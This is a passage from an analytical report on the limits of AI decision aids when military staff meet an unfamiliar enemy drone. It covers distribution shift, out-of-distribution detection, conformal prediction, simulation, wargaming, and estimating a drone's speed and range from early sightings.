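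Steier and colleagues at RAND recommend dividing the dataset into segments to see how much performance changes over time. For example, engineers could train a drone classifier on January's records and test it on each later month's. If accuracy is 95% in January and drops by four percentage points a month, it will be 79% in May. A staff that needs at least 80% would have to retrain the model before May. They call the speed of this loss a data decay rate, and the time until complete retraining the system's shelf life.

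They also recommend standard statistical checks such as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Suppose 90% of last year's drone tracks were slower than 180 km/h, but only 55% of this month's are. The gap at that speed is 0.35. With 1,000 old tracks and 100 new ones, a gap above about 0.14 would be unlikely by chance, so the test would signal a shift. With only five new tracks, the threshold rises to roughly 0.6, so a gap of 0.35 could easily occur by chance.

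Such methods suit cybersecurity because defenders can collect many malicious files and take each one apart, whereas a unit facing a new drone may have only five tracks. A decay rate also assumes that change continues at about the same pace as before. Staff can use it to schedule retraining, but not to predict that a workshop will fit a better engine next week.

### What theory can guarantee

Computer scientists have worked out how large the error can become under a shift. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied models that learn from plentiful labelled data in a source domain and then have to work in a target domain with few labels or none. Here, the known drones are the source and the new drone is the target. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a drone can reach 250 km, their bound is

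target error ≤ source error + distance between the domains + joint error

The source error is the model's error rate on known drones. The distance compares the sensor records of old and new drones without using their labels. Roughly, it is small if models of the kind the engineers are using cannot easily distinguish the two sets of records. The joint error is the lowest combined error rate on old and new drones that any single model of that kind could achieve. If these terms were 5%, 10% and 3%, the model would be wrong about the new drone at most 18% of the time.

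Before the first encounter, the staff can calculate only the source error, by testing the model on records of known drones that they kept out of training. To estimate the distance, they need records of the new drone but not labels, so a few days of radar tracks might be enough. For the joint error, they need labeled records, meaning flights for which somebody has established what the drone could do.

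The drone with extra fuel shows why the joint error matters. Suppose that no drone of the old version could reach 250 km, that every drone of the new version can, and that the two versions look identical in pictures. A model that answers "no" for this picture has a source error of zero, and the distance is also zero. But any answer is wrong for one version, so the joint error is 100%. The bound is therefore 100%, and the model is in fact wrong about every new drone. An engineer who checked only the source error and the distance would have expected no errors.

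Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a version of the bound that measures the difference between old and new data by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If no record of the new drone resembles any old one, this term alone is 1, and the bound allows an error rate of 100%. Tian's version also contains a term for sampling error, which shrinks with more recordings of known drones, but those recordings don't reduce the distance.

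A bound of 100% means there is no mathematical guarantee that the model will be right about the new drone, though it may still be right if the drone happens to follow the old pattern.

A better algorithm does not remove the problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) considers a learner with labelled old data and unlabelled new data under three possible assumptions: the old and new records are similar, some single model works well on both, and a given record implies the same answer in both. It proves that without either of the first two, the remaining assumptions cannot guarantee success for any algorithm. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) shows that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples required can grow without limit as the set of possible records grows. It also identifies settings in which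 most of those examples can be unlabelled, which is useful because a radar track of a new drone is easier to get than a measurement of its maximum range.

These theorems concern the worst case, but analysts often know something that narrows the possibilities, such as the fuel consumption of an engine they recognise. A classifier trained only on labelled pictures lacks this knowledge.

### Detecting that a drone is unfamiliar

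Software that cannot guarantee a correct answer might still detect that a drone is unfamiliar and withhold its answer. Out-of-distribution detection methods flag inputs unlike the training data. Open-set recognition builds this into a classifier, which names the types it was trained on and marks everything else as unknown. The National Academies concluded in 2023 that AI models cannot robustly detect unfamiliar inputs. Since then, several teams have published figures for one version of the problem, in which a receiver recognises drones by their radio signals.

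A simple way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to mark anything below a set softmax confidence as unknown. This fails whenever an unfamiliar input gets high confidence, as in the examples above. Other methods measure how far the input is from the known types, or train a second model to compress and rebuild familiar inputs and treat a poor reconstruction as a sign of novelty.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fusion of ZC Sequences and Time-Frequency Images for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested several of these methods on a home-built drone with a communication module from DJI, a large maker of civilian drones. This resembles the military case of a workshop putting a commercial radio on its own airframe. A model that used the raw signal and softmax confidence flagged the drone as unknown 13.6% of the time, and one that used images of the signal did so 42.9% of the time. The team's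 own method, which also searched for synchronisation patterns typical of DJI radios, reached 78.8%, still missing about one signal in five. These figures are averages over a wide range of noise levels. The paper gives no separate false-alarm rate, so the results do not show how many known drones the method would wrongly reject.

Liu, Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics*, used distance to detect unknown drones. Their system turns each signal into a point, so the signals from each known drone type form a cloud. It measures how far a new signal lies from the centre of each cloud, allowing for the cloud's spread. It then assigns the signal to the nearest type, or rejects it as unknown if its distance exceeds that type's average by more than three standard deviations. If the distances are normally distributed,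 fewer than 3 in 1,000 signals from a known drone lie beyond this threshold.

The team trained the system on 18 drone types, held back six, and reports that it rejected the six. They caution that they tried only one division into known and unknown types, and that the normal distribution may not hold in more complicated radio environments. When another program sorted the rejected signals into groups, it split one drone across two groups, probably because hovering, recording and navigating produce different signals. An analyst who relied on the groups might have counted one new drone as two. When the team retrained the classifier to add the new types without using any old examples, its accuracy on the old types fell to 0%. Keeping five examples of each type restored it to 100%.

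The most useful false-alarm figures come from *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025), which divided 25 signal types into 20 known and five unknown. Its method generates artificial signals of known types and uses those that the classifier mislabels as training examples of unknown drones. The system detected 96.1% of the signals from unknown types and correctly identified 95.1% of those from known types, so it wrongly rejected fewer than 5% of the known ones. A rival method detected almost all the unknown signals but correctly identified only 90.9% of the known ones.

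That experiment used easy conditions. Fifteen of the types hovered indoors, 5 m from the receiver, and the researchers left out signals recorded at medium and long distances because many were too weak. When they skipped the noise-removal step, the share of unknown signals caught fell from 96% to 65%.

False alarms are more serious because new drones are rare. In the experiment, a fifth of the types were unknown, and about 16% of the signals marked as unknown came from known types. Suppose instead that only one signal in 1,000 comes from a new drone. Among 10,000 signals, the system would catch nine or ten of the ten new ones, but at a false-alarm rate of 4.9% it would also mark about 490 of the 9,990 familiar ones as unknown. Only about one alarm in 50 would be correct, and officers would soon learn to ignore them. Requiring several alarms from the same drone would help if the errors were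 independent, but a known drone with a faulty transmitter could set off the alarm every time.

Better algorithms can improve these figures only up to a limit. The share of the new drone's signals that a rule marks as unknown can exceed the share of known drones' signals it marks by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions of signals. If this distance is 0.1 and the staff accept 5% false alarms, no rule can catch more than 15% of the new drone's signals. For the drone with extra fuel and an unchanged radio, the distance is zero, so every rule marks its signals as unknown exactly as often as the old version's.

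Even a correct alarm shows only that the radio is unfamiliar. It would go off for a known drone with a new radio, even if the drone's range had not changed, and would miss a drone with a new engine and the old radio. The software can detect a change in performance only by comparing its predictions with what happened in at least one battle.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's single answer into an interval or set of answers that contains the truth at a chosen rate. Suppose engineers have a model that estimates a drone's range from photographs, and 99 drones with measured ranges that they did not use in training. They run the model on all 99 and sort the errors by size, smallest first. For 90% coverage they take the 90th error, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If that error is 60 km and the model estimates 200 km for another drone, the conformal interval is 140 to 260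 km.

Intervals built this way contain the true range at least 90% of the time, even if the model is poor, though a poor model produces wide intervals. The guarantee requires the next drone to be exchangeable with the 99, meaning its error is equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking. A drone drawn at random from the same population meets this condition.

In this example the interval happens to include the depot at 250 km, so the aid would mark it as possibly within range. But the new drone is not a random draw from the old population. If its builders have doubled its fuel capacity, its true range may be 400 km, and the interval of 140 to 260 km would still be labelled 90%. Engineers can give more weight to whichever of the 99 drones most resemble the new one. But to choose the weights correctly, they need to know how common each kind of record is among the new drones, and they have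 no sample to estimate this from.

The same ranking can serve as an alarm. Engineers score each of the 99 known drones on how unusual it looks, count how many score at least as high as the new one, add one and divide by 100. If none does, the result is 0.01. An aid that raises an alarm when the result is 0.05 or lower will do so for at most 5% of known drones, as long as these keep coming from the same population. This is better than choosing a threshold by eye because the staff can limit the false-alarm rate in advance, but it doesn't guarantee how many new drones the alarm will catch.

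### What the aid should show when it has no answer

None of these methods is reliable enough alone, so commanders have to decide when to use the software's answer. The CSET study *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) suggests that they consider the system's scope, its data and how people work with it.

On scope, they warn that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, and that a flexible tool without defined uses can confuse its operators. A usable statement of scope for a drone classifier would list the drone types it covers, the sensors and the dates of the records. An officer who sees a drone that is not on the list would then have a reason to distrust the label, even if the confidence figure is high. RAND's *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* similarly recommends that analysts use the limits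 of the training data to anticipate a system's errors.

Probasco and colleagues also separate predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. A drone's range depends on its fuel, engine and drag, so an engineer with partial information can at least calculate limits. Where the drone will go depends on its operators' choices, for which there are no accurate models. They think the uncertainty in a question such as "What will the enemy do?" cannot be eliminated. A decision aid should therefore keep "this drone can reach the depot" apart from "this drone will attack the depot". If it combines the two into a single threat score, an officer cannot tell which part is weak. The two kinds of prediction are not fully separate for a drone, because its range also depends on how much of the payload its operators choose to use for fuel.

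Probasco and colleagues argue that because combat data is scarce, traditional intelligence methods, which draw on a richer understanding of context, can be more valuable than an AI system. The analyst who recognises a civilian engine in a photograph is an example.

People using the system may accept its output too readily, especially under stress. Language models can make this worse by generating false justifications for a wrong answer. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adds that officers struggle to verify recommendations under time pressure, and that the software shapes their options before they see them. If the software has left the depot out of every plan because it used another vehicle's range, an officer will not correct the mistake by choosing carefully among the plans.

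CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their staff may use a decision aid. It also recommends that operators train and in some cases pass examinations, and that units certify themselves regularly and record the system's errors. These safeguards are general and set no threshold for suspending the aid's use when an unfamiliar vehicle appears. A commander could set one, for example by requiring an analyst to approve any label for a drone that falls outside the stated scope.

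For the drone near the depot, the display could begin with "no matching type". It could name the most similar known drone for comparison, but the planner should not use that drone's figures in its calculations unless an analyst approves them. The display could also show the estimated range of 180 to 450 km and the basis for it, which is the recognised engine and the probable space for fuel. The planner could then test each course of action at both ends of the range. If a plan works at 180 km but loses the depot at 450 km, the commander can see that the choice depends on the drone's actual range, which is unknown.

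Based on the look-alike's figures, the defenders would need four interceptors to reach the 90% target. If each interceptor has only a 20% chance of success, they would need eleven. The aid could show both numbers, along with the observation that would help most, such as a radar track that follows the drone more than 250 km from its launch site.

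## How simulation and wargames stand in for missing data

When nobody has measured a new drone's range, staff can test a plan against an assumed range of 180 km and then against 450 km. This is a small simulation study. Militaries do the same on a larger scale by running combat simulations across many assumed values, generating artificial sensor records, having software agents fight the same battle thousands of times, or having people play it out in a wargame. All four methods can be useful before any sensor has recorded the drone, but they rely on what people already know or assume about it.

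### Running a simulation across many assumptions

In a parameter sweep, analysts run the same simulated battle many times, changing one or more assumed values each time. For the drone near the fuel depot, they might try flight ranges from 180 to 450 km, speeds from 140 to 260 km/h, and chances from 0.2 to 0.5 that one interceptor brings it down. They simulate the attack for each combination and tabulate the conditions under which each plan protects the depot. Ten values for each of three unknowns take 1,000 runs, but ten values for each of six take a million, so analysts often draw combinations at random instead, a method called Monte Carlo simulation.

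The table shows which unknowns most affect the outcome. If the drone's range matters a lot and its speed hardly at all, intelligence staff know to find out the range first. To turn the table into a probability of success, analysts also have to decide how likely each value is.

Suppose the new drone carries a missile, and analysts believe that its weapon reach, the greatest distance at which it can hit a target, is normally distributed with a mean of 55 km and a standard deviation of 2.5 km. A commander wants to place a command post outside that reach. At 57 km from the drone, the post is 0.8 standard deviations beyond the mean and has a 21% chance of being in reach. At 60 km, it is two standard deviations beyond the mean, and the chance falls to 2%. Moving back 3 km appears to cut the risk by about 90%.

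If the true reach is 70 km, both answers are useless, because the post is within reach at either distance and moving it achieved nothing. Under the analysts' distribution, a reach of 70 km or more has about a one-in-a-billion probability, so even a million random runs would almost certainly not include such a case.

The 2.5 km figure causes the problem because it leaves out the chance that the analysts have identified the wrong missile, as may have happened with the Magura V7. It might be a fair estimate of the uncertainty if they have identified the right one. If they allowed a 10% chance of a different missile with a mean reach of 70 km and a standard deviation of 5 km, the risk at 60 km would be 12% instead of 2%. The commander would have to move the post to about 74 km to get back to 2%. A careful sweep therefore varies the analysts' confidence as well as their best guess.

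Analysts can also work backwards from an outcome to the parameter values that would produce it. Grimes and colleagues did this with STARS, their company's simulation of sensors under air attack. They ran a scenario many times with different values, then trained a model on the results to infer the values from the outcome. They then used the model to find the settings needed to recreate a real test flight in the simulation. They argue that this justifies more confidence in simulating similar flights where nobody has collected data.

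This calibration is the part of the work they demonstrated on real data. They give no figure for how closely the simulated flight matched the real one. Even a close match can have several explanations. For example, a drone that climbs slowly may have a weak engine or a heavy load of fuel, and its range would be very different in each case.

Their other ideas for dealing with unknown threats are proposals. One is to take well-known drones, hide some of the data on how strongly they reflect radar, and train a model to fill in what is missing, including speed and altitude. Another is to have a second AI control the simulated threat and loosen the limits on its speed or altitude, to find what would defeat the defence. They also describe a model that rates radar arrangements from simplified pictures of a simulated battle, but they give only hypothetical examples and report no accuracy. The gap-filling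 proposal has the same weakness as the look-alike in the threat library, because a model trained on known drones will fill the gaps with their characteristics. The second AI could simulate a drone faster than any in the records, but someone would still have to decide how much faster it could go.

### Synthetic sensor data

A detector must be trained on pictures or radar returns, which engineers can make artificially. They start with a three-dimensional model of the drone, a set of backgrounds and a description of the sensor. A program then places the drone in the scene at random positions and angles, and saves each image with a label that gives the drone's location. This produces thousands of training images of a vehicle the engineers may never have photographed.

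Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026), in *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, made 20,000 synthetic images for training ground-based thermal cameras to detect quadcopters. They downloaded 2,000 photographs and kept 1,751. One AI model described each photograph in words, and a second turned the descriptions into backgrounds that looked like thermal images. The team discarded backgrounds with obvious faults, leaving 1,362. They used 3D software to add up to three quadcopters to each scene, along with fog and movement, and then added noise and blur to some of the images. The software labelled all 29,945 quadcopters automatically, which would have been slow by hand.

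The images resembled thermal images, but the team did not calculate how hot a motor or battery would get. They gave the quadcopters a random brightness and made them brighter against dark backgrounds. They then tested several detectors on 3,000 real thermal images. Detectors trained only on synthetic images did not generalise well to the real ones. Adding just 100 real images improved accuracy substantially. Liiv and colleagues conclude that synthetic images are a useful addition to real thermal data but cannot replace it.

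Researchers call the loss of accuracy the synthetic-to-real gap. The review *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) attributes it to differences in object appearance, environment, sensor, background complexity and scene composition. *Performance Optimization of YOLO-FEDER FusionNet for Robust Drone Detection* (2025) describes two common remedies, which are to train on a mixture of real and synthetic images or to train on synthetic images first and then adjust the model with real ones.

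Both remedies require real images, and the staff have none of the new drone. But they have the camera, so they can photograph drones they already own and use those images to train the detector on the camera's noise and contrast. Synthetic images would then only need to show the detector what the new drone looks like. This might work, but the thermal experiment did not test it, because its synthetic and real images showed drones of the same general kind.

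Synthetic images also allow experiments that nobody could do with real drones. *Drone Detection Using a Low-Power Neuromorphic Virtual Tripwire* (2025) tested a network trained on real recordings against synthetic drones, some with spinning propellers and some with none. The network detected both equally well, so it had evidently learned the shape of the body and not the movement of the propellers. It might therefore miss a drone with an unusual body. The difference between real and synthetic data was small at altitudes of 5 and 10 m but larger at 15 m, and a military observer would usually be much farther away than that.

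Engineers who do not know what a new drone will carry can generate synthetic images of many possible payloads. *SimD3* (2026) presents a synthetic dataset that includes drones with different payloads and several species of bird that a detector might mistake for drones. It reports that combining this dataset with real data made detection more robust. More variety can help a detector find the drone near the depot, but it does not help the staff estimate the drone's range, because extra fuel does not show in a picture.

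### Software agents that learn by playing

In self-play, copies of a program play against each other and learn from the results. Engineers supply a simulation, a list of the actions each side can take, and a score for winning or losing. At first the copies act roughly at random. After each game, the training procedure makes the program more likely to repeat choices that led to a good score, and the improved program then plays against a copy of itself. After many thousands of games, the program has a set of tactics and an estimate of how often they win.

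This appeals to military planners partly because people cannot list the things that would never occur to them, however hard they think. Black and Darken (2024), two researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School, take this problem from the economist Thomas Schelling. They hope that software agents with their own goals could get around it, because the agents would not share the habits that officers acquire over decades. For example, an agent might learn to send a cheap drone ahead of an expensive one to draw out the defender's interceptors, even if no programmer had thought of it.

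This hope is more plausible for tactics than for equipment. An agent can combine the actions in a simulation in new ways but cannot add an action that the programmers left out. If they had modelled the Magura as a boat that could only ram ships, it would never have shot down a helicopter, even in ten million games. Black and Darken also caution that a realistic wargame has many more starting positions and possible moves than the games AI has mastered, from checkers to StarCraft II.

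*Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, an early RAND study by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), connected learning algorithms to a standard US Department of Defense combat simulation. The resulting agents flew highly simplified missions against air defences and learned to cooperate, so that strike aircraft exploited the effects of jammers and decoys on a surface-to-air missile site. The researchers expected the trained agents to adapt fairly easily to changes in the number or position of aircraft and missiles, but made no such prediction for a missile site with different capabilities.

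Zhang and colleagues also had very little to check their results against. Few real missions have been flown against air defences compared with the amount of data machine learning normally uses, and almost all of them succeeded, so the record contains few examples of what makes a mission fail. They also describe a trade-off between speed and accuracy. A fast simulation lets agents play more games, but simplifying it may teach them tactics that would not work with real aircraft. They could not say how much computing time a realistic battle between dozens of aircraft and dozens of missile sites would take.

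RAND later tested AI on planning routes through enemy air defences (Scholl, Briggs and colleagues, 2024), in the mission-planning volume of the five-volume series that includes the cybersecurity study by Steier and colleagues. On fixed problems, AI typically did worse than operations research, an older method that uses mathematics to find the best solution. But AI could respond faster when the situation changed, for example when a new missile site appeared during the flight. The RAND team suggested using AI to revise a route in seconds instead of minutes, which would give human planners time to work out a better one.

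A fast planner could be useful against a sudden threat such as a newly sighted drone, but the new route depends on the reach the planner assumes for the drone. If it assumes 55 km when the true figure is 70 km, it will send an aircraft through a gap that does not exist.

### What people add in a wargame

Human players bring knowledge that nobody has programmed into a simulation. In a typical wargame, according to an article in War on the Rocks, each team develops a course of action and writes orders. A separate group of adjudicators, often subject-matter experts, then decides what happens when the two sides carry out their orders. They use the best data they have, debate what it doesn't cover, and may roll dice to represent chance. Ellison and Shepherd's *Might Wargaming be Another Instance Where "Anything You Can Do, AI Can Do Better"?* describes such a game as a thought experiment in which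 players draw on their experience, evidence and theory.

A wargame starts with what the players know, a scenario and a set of assumed capabilities. It produces a record of what the players tried and why, which can suggest how an opponent might use a new vehicle but doesn't measure how the vehicle performs. For example, if the rules give a drone a 70% chance of hitting its target and players fire 20 shots, about 14 should hit. That result comes from the rule, so it isn't evidence about the real drone.

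For a RAND experiment with robotic combat vehicles, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, changed the rules and combat statistics of a commercial tabletop game to include two kinds of unmanned vehicle, remotely controlled and fully autonomous. Players fought two company-level battles between American and Russian forces, a baseline game and one with more advanced AI. According to Keller (2021), in *Armored combat vehicles experts seek to determine...*, the American force had remotely controlled vehicles in the baseline game and autonomous ones in the second, which was set in the 2030s. The Russian force had conventional armoured vehicles in both.

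The players found that the remotely operated vehicles had serious weaknesses that an opponent could easily exploit. Keller points out that destroying the crewed vehicle that controls the robots effectively disables them too. Players also sent robotic vehicles ahead as armed scouts and often used them openly as bait. As the games went on, players on both sides discussed what the vehicles could and could not do, and changed how they used them.

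The games' rules assumed how well the vehicles would perform. In a journal version of the study, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) explain that they based the rules partly on the Army's changing plans for robots. They also gave some vehicles the ability to find, identify and attack targets without human intervention, which the Army did not envision. So the games could not establish how well an autonomous vehicle would shoot, or how often jamming would stop a remotely controlled one. They do provide evidence that players given such vehicles would use them as bait. Tarraf and colleagues recommend games of this kind to help operators and engineers work out together what a future vehicle would need to do.

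Commanders defending the depot could use the result in the same way. If players keep sending the unfamiliar drone first to use up interceptors, the staff could consider holding some back, even without knowing the drone's range. But a wargame cannot provide the numbers they need to decide whether they can spare four or eight. Another article in War on the Rocks recommends doing other studies after a game. If a player on the opposing side makes a surprising move, analysts can search the real opponent's doctrine and past behaviour for signs that it would do the same, and engineers can do the technical analysis. The article cites RAND's games about a Russian attack on the Baltic states, which were followed by more detailed studies of particular capabilities.

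### Where AI has entered wargames

The wargames volume in the same RAND series as the study by Steier and colleagues offers a useful way to sort the recent programmes. Geist, Frank and Menthe (2024) divide the work of a wargame into preparing, playing, adjudicating and interpreting it. They ask where AI is technically feasible and worth the cost, which also depends on whether the game is meant to explore systems, innovate, try alternative conditions or evaluate something. A new drone raises different problems in each of these jobs. Software that prepares maps and briefing papers can be useful without a figure for the drone's range, but software that adjudicates an attack on the depot has to use one.

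*Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report from George Mason University's National Security Institute, describes a 2026 game about the Arctic for defence attachés from NATO countries, in which AI played the adversary. The AI behaved like a highly rational state, which can in some circumstances underrepresent leaders' psychology, a regime's incentives and political volatility. The report recommends that designers make the software's decision logic transparent and spell out the adversary's objectives. An excessively rational opponent could mislead defenders about when they will see an unfamiliar drone, because it would use the drone wherever it is most effective, while a real government might save it for a symbolic target or rush it into service for a national holiday.

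The US Army's Command and General Staff College has also tried AI in a wargaming experiment, described in Small Wars Journal (2026). The article examines how novice planners used the tools and recommends expanding their use, but notes that joint planning doctrine emphasizes human judgment. Novices have the most to gain from software that suggests enemy responses, but they are probably also the least likely to notice when a response depends on a capability the software invented.

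Professional wargamers disagree about how much of a wargame to hand over to AI. Defense One's *Should I use AI in my wargame?* (2025), written by a group of them, offers a framework for using language models that they considered untrustworthy. It describes a panel discussion in which speakers proposed AI copies of real decision makers, AI analysis of courses of action, and AI-written materials for a game that people otherwise run by hand. The last is the safest with a new drone, since a person can correct the materials before anyone plays.

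China's military has also invested in simulation and wargaming. Black and Darken describe AlphaWar, an AI-based wargaming simulation inspired by a program that plays StarCraft II, and Mozi, which the Chinese military uses for training, education and developing AI agents. Mozi's designers modelled it on a commercial wargame that the United States and many NATO partners use.

Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* reports that AI-enabled games make up a very small part of US wargaming, and that the experiments are fragmented and poorly instrumented. Scale AI sells AI services to the military and would benefit if their use expanded. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) likewise argues that the technology is available or emerging but that the military lacks the organisation to adopt it. It proposes a crisis simulation centre under a senior official. Better organisation would allow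 more games, but staff would still have to assume performance figures for a drone that nobody has measured.

### Whether a simulation only returns its assumptions

Critics object that a simulation can only return what its designers put in. If a designer assumes that a drone can reach 55 km, a command post at 60 km will survive in the simulation, and a thousand runs will add no evidence about the real drone. Many runs can even do harm if a commander mistakes them for a large amount of data. The same problem arises in simulations of future equipment. Breaking Defense (2019) reported on a US Army simulation in which a captain led a 40-person platoon with technologies that did not yet exist, though an Army robotics official insisted that they were feasible in the fairly near term.

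The war in Ukraine is an example of what designers can leave out. Many people had expected a swift, conventional war. Scotty Black, the Marine Corps lieutenant colonel who wrote the 2024 paper with Darken, said on a panel that they were wrong partly because wargamers could not really model certain factors, including "the impact that small, cheap drones had on the conflict." The software company Red Hat sponsored FedScoop's *AI revolutionizes military wargaming*, which reported his remarks, and other speakers on the panel had technology to promote. But Black works on military simulation, so he was describing a failure in his own field.

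Gentile, Jackson and colleagues at RAND found a different kind of error when they compared their own wargames with the war in Ukraine. They had spent up to eight years designing and running games about Russia, mostly about an attack on the Baltic states. *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* (2023) reports that the real Russian force was worse equipped and trained than they had expected, and had supply problems from very early in the war. The force also could not use on a large scale some capabilities it had demonstrated on a small scale in Syria and the Donbas. A few successful flights by a new drone might be equally poor evidence of what happens when an army tries to operate hundreds of them.

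The war in Ukraine was an imperfect test of these games because Moscow expected resistance to collapse quickly, whereas the games assumed that it would prepare more seriously for a war with NATO. Still, Gentile and colleagues took the comparison as a reminder that designers should explain their assumptions, and why they matter, to anyone who might draw lessons from a game. Because the games overestimated Russian forces and the models Black described underestimated the effect of small drones, a staff can't correct for such errors by assuming that every enemy capability is greater than the model shows.

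### Evidence from randomised simulation

Robotics researchers have tested an answer to part of the objection, called domain randomisation. They deliberately vary the simulation instead of trying to make one version exactly right. *AirDreamer* (2026), a navigation system for drones, trains on simulated drones that differ in mass, resistance to turning, thrust relative to weight and motor response speed. Most of these values are set by multiplying the simulator's standard value by a random factor. A controller that can fly thousands of slightly different simulated drones is more likely to fly a real one that matches none of them exactly.

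Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, tested this at Delft University of Technology with two racing quadcopters, one with 3-inch and one with 5-inch propellers. The smaller drone had about half the thrust-to-weight ratio of the larger one, and its motors turned about 50% faster. The team trained neural networks in simulation to fly each drone through a figure-eight course of gates. They trained some networks on the drone's exact measured characteristics, and others with each characteristic varied randomly by up to 10%, 20% or 30%. They also trained one general network on ranges wide enough to include both drones.

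The networks without randomisation scored highest in simulation but failed on real drones. When the team repeated the smaller drone's real flights in simulation, the network without randomisation passed 46 gates in 12 seconds, but the real drone passed only five to seven. With 10% randomisation, the real drone passed 38 or 39. The general network passed 31 and could also fly the larger drone, but was somewhat slower than the specialised networks. The team flew each network only three times on a given drone, but the difference between about six gates and about 39 is too large to be explained by chance.

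Later papers report similar results. *E2E-Fly* (2026) describes another training system for quadcopters and reports that networks trained in its simulation flew physical drones without retraining. In *SkyJEPA* (2026), a model was trained on randomised simulation and then tested outdoors on a 1.3 kg quadcopter, including flights with a different payload and with different propellers. An opponent's workshop might make the same kinds of changes.

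So a simulation can be wrong in its details and still produce software that works on a real vehicle, which weakens the broad form of the objection. The Delft experiment also shows where the method stops working. Networks tuned for one drone crashed almost every time in a simulation of the other, even with 30% randomisation. The smaller drone had a thrust coefficient of 14.3, so a variation of 30% covered values from about 10 to 18.6. The larger drone's coefficient of 27.1 was far above anything in the network's training and, like the 70 km missile, outside the range that the designers had allowed.

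The general network covered both drones because Ferede and colleagues had estimated each drone's characteristics from manual flights and then chosen ranges that included both. Analysts facing a new enemy drone have to choose the ranges without measurements, and very wide ranges have drawbacks. The general network passed fewer gates than the specialised ones, and a defence that has to work against every possible drone needs more interceptors or must keep its command posts farther back.

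A controller also has an easier task than a forecaster. The Delft network received the racing drone's position, speed and attitude 1,000 times a second, so it could correct an error almost immediately. A planner who estimates a new drone's range before its first mission gets no feedback until it flies. The racing results are therefore good evidence that simulation can train software to act under uncertainty, but much weaker evidence that simulation can predict an unmeasured range.

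Staff can run a simulation across a range of values to find the point at which a plan fails, instead of estimating the probability that it will succeed. If a depot has four interceptors and needs at least a 90% chance of stopping a drone, each interceptor needs roughly a 44% chance of bringing it down. Analysts can calculate that threshold without judging how likely any particular value is, and the commander can compare it with evidence as it arrives. But the result is only useful if the simulation includes the right kind of attack. If analysts modelled a Magura naval drone with only explosives, they could vary its speed and range widely and never find a distance at which it endangered a helicopter. Somebody, perhaps a player in a wargame, would first have to suggest putting a missile on the boat.

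## What the first encounters reveal about speed, range and munitions

Once the drone near the fuel depot starts flying missions, the staff can replace assumptions with observations. A handful of encounters, meaning occasions when somebody observes the drone in action, will give a good figure for its cruising speed. Range takes longer to estimate, because most missions stop short of the drone's limit. Munitions can take longer still, since a weapon it carries on one mission in twenty may go unseen for weeks.

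### Cruising speed and top speed

Suppose that radars track the drone on nine flights at an average of 240 km/h, with a standard deviation of 15 km/h between flights. The standard error, or typical error of an average over n flights, is 15/√n, which is 5 km/h for nine flights. Because the staff must also estimate the standard deviation from these nine flights, a 95% interval for the average speed is slightly wider than two standard errors each way, from about 228 to 252 km/h. For a target 150 km away, that means 36 to 39 minutes of warning. Halving the standard error would take 36 flights, but few defenders would need that much precision.

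Averaging removes only the errors that differ between flights. Radar measures speed over the ground, so if the same 20 km/h tailwind blew on all nine flights, the average would overstate the vehicle's airspeed by 20 km/h, and ninety more flights in that wind would not correct it.

Top speed is harder to learn because the drone may seldom use it. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence shows Russian jet drone components* (2025), Ukraine's military intelligence service, GUR, puts the speed of Russia's jet-powered Geran-3, part of a series of one-way attack drones that began as the Iranian Shahed, at 300–370 km/h. It adds that the drone reaches its maximum mainly over defended areas and in the final descent, so a radar crew elsewhere on the route would record a lower speed. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who now advises Ukraine's president, said in 24 Kanal's *У них є багато недоліків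 і тільки одна перевага* that the Russians had pushed jet-powered Shaheds to 500 km/h, apparently on short strikes near the border, but that the average was about 300 km/h.

The gap was larger for the next jet models. ArmyInform's *Intelligence reveals characteristics and component base of Russia's new Geran-5 UAV* (2026) gives GUR's January figure for the Geran-5's cruising speed as 450–600 km/h. Nine months later, in UNN's *Russian "Geran-5" drones are already accelerating to 1,000 km/h*, Beskrestnov reported that Ukraine had recorded the type at 1,000 km/h while manoeuvring. A new variant may account for part of the difference. Either way, an interceptor crew could not have predicted the higher speed from even a precise average of cruising speeds. The average is the right figure for calculating warning time, but an interceptor has to catch the drone at whatever speed it reaches in the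 last few kilometres. To plan for interception, the staff can only record the highest speed observed so far and treat it as a minimum for the drone's top speed.

### Range and the longest flight

The same problem is worse for range. A drone that flies 600 km has a range of at least 600 km, but its track would look the same whether it arrived with an empty tank or a half-full one. Statisticians call this a censored observation because it gives only a lower bound.

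Analysts need an assumption about how the owner chooses missions to turn these bounds into an estimate. The simplest is that flight distances are uniformly distributed up to the true range R, so a short mission is as likely as a long one. The chance that one flight covers no more than m kilometres is then m/R, and the chance that n independent flights all stay within m is (m/R)^n.

Suppose the longest of four flights is 800 km. Four random points divide the line from 0 to R into five gaps, which are equal on average, so the longest flight tends to fall one gap short of the end, at 4R/5. Multiplying by 5/4 corrects for this and gives 1,000 km. In general, if M is the longest of n flights, the estimate is

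R̂ = M × (n + 1)/n

The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions would equal the true range. Allied statisticians used a version of it in the Second World War to estimate German tank production from serial numbers.

A single estimate can still be far off, so the staff also need an upper limit. They look for the range at which a longest flight of only 800 km would be a 5% accident:

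(800/R)^4 = 0.05, so R = 800/0.05^(1/4) ≈ 1,690 km

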